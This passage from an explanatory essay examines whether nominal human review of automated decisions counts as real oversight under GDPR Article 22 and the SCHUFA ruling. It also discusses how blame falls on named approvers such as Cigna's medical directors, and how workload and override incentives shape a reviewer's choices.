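Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid this restriction just by having an employee click "approve". If the employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. To count as human involvement, the review must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all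 the relevant data.

By that standard, a Polish clerk who had no time to consider the case would probably not count, even though the clerk could refuse the profile. A low override rate alone wouldn't prove this, so an authority would have to look at what reviewers read, how long they had and what happened to those who disagreed.

In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered a case in which the human step took place at a different company from the automated one. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the score to lenders. After a lender refused someone a loan, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred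 the case, a bank almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was too low.

The judgment prevents a situation where the lender can't explain the score and the agency isn't responsible for the refusal. It doesn't specify how much independent thought a loan officer must add before the score stops being decisive. An officer who also examined income and savings, and regularly decided against what the score indicated, would have a much better claim to be making the decision.

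The two laws also cover different software. The AI Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. Fixed scoring like Poland's, or code matching of the kind Cigna describes, could therefore fall outside Article 14, even though Poland and Cigna are among the best-documented cases of people approving a computer's output with little review. Article 22 covers automated processing of personal data whether or not the software counts as AI.

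### Who takes the blame

Cigna's denial letters carried the signature of a medical director who, according to ProPublica, had never seen the patient's records. If a denial was wrong, that doctor appeared responsible. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples to absorb the force of a crash. In a 2019 passage quoted in The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, she writes that a person in a complex automated system may be the part that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the whole system fails.

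Good record-keeping can make this worse. Suppose Alice's manager doubles her queue to 400 refunds, and Alice approves the 480-dollar refund after eight seconds. The evidence snapshot and the bound approval will show what was on her screen and what she released, but not that her manager had doubled the queue. To assign blame fairly, the shop would also have to record how many refunds were waiting, what target she had and who set it.

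Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by giving people responsibility for preventing harm without the ability to prevent it. A reviewer needs enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to act on it. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) argues that time pressure and productivity targets can make deferring to a machine the rational choice, and that a right to override is worth little if reviewers can't use it in practice. Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, argues that people can't perform the oversight expected of them, and that requiring it lends legitimacy to faulty government algorithms (2022, quoted in Kandikatla and Radeljić). He would have institutions justify their use of an algorithm instead of relying on an individual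 to catch its mistakes.

There is still a good case for naming an approver, even one who rarely intervenes. A customer who thinks a decision is wrong can ask a particular person to explain it. An approver who expects to explain decisions may also check them more carefully. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which social accountability reduced automation bias.

The Cigna case also provides some support. The internal spreadsheet listed directors by name with the number of cases each had handled, and those figures helped reporters show that nobody could have reviewed the claims properly. If software had issued the denials with no doctor's name attached, reporters would have had no implausible workload to discover. The lawsuit that followed is against the company, not the doctors. Naming the approver can therefore expose the people who designed the job, if outsiders eventually see the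 records.

But accountability can also make reviewers less willing to intervene. Polish clerks feared trouble over an override, while a clerk who accepted a wrong profile could point to the computer. Let *p* be the probability that the computer is wrong, *A* the trouble a clerk expects from accepting a wrong profile and *O* the trouble from overriding a correct one. A clerk who wants to stay out of trouble will override only if

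*p* × *A* > (1 − *p*) × *O*

If wrongly accepting a recommendation and wrongly overriding it bring the clerk equal trouble, the clerk overrides whenever the computer is more likely wrong than right. If a wrong override brings nine times as much trouble, the clerk has to be more than 90% sure that the computer is wrong. The Home Office requires reasons only from caseworkers who don't accept a recommendation, which also discourages overrides, though less strongly.

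A named approver is therefore most useful when the organisation examines approvals as closely as rejections, and when the approver has the time, evidence and authority to decide differently. If Alice had all three and approved a 480-dollar refund without looking at the price, it is fair to hold her responsible. If a target left her only eight seconds to decide, the manager who set the target should answer for the refund, and the shop's records should name them both.
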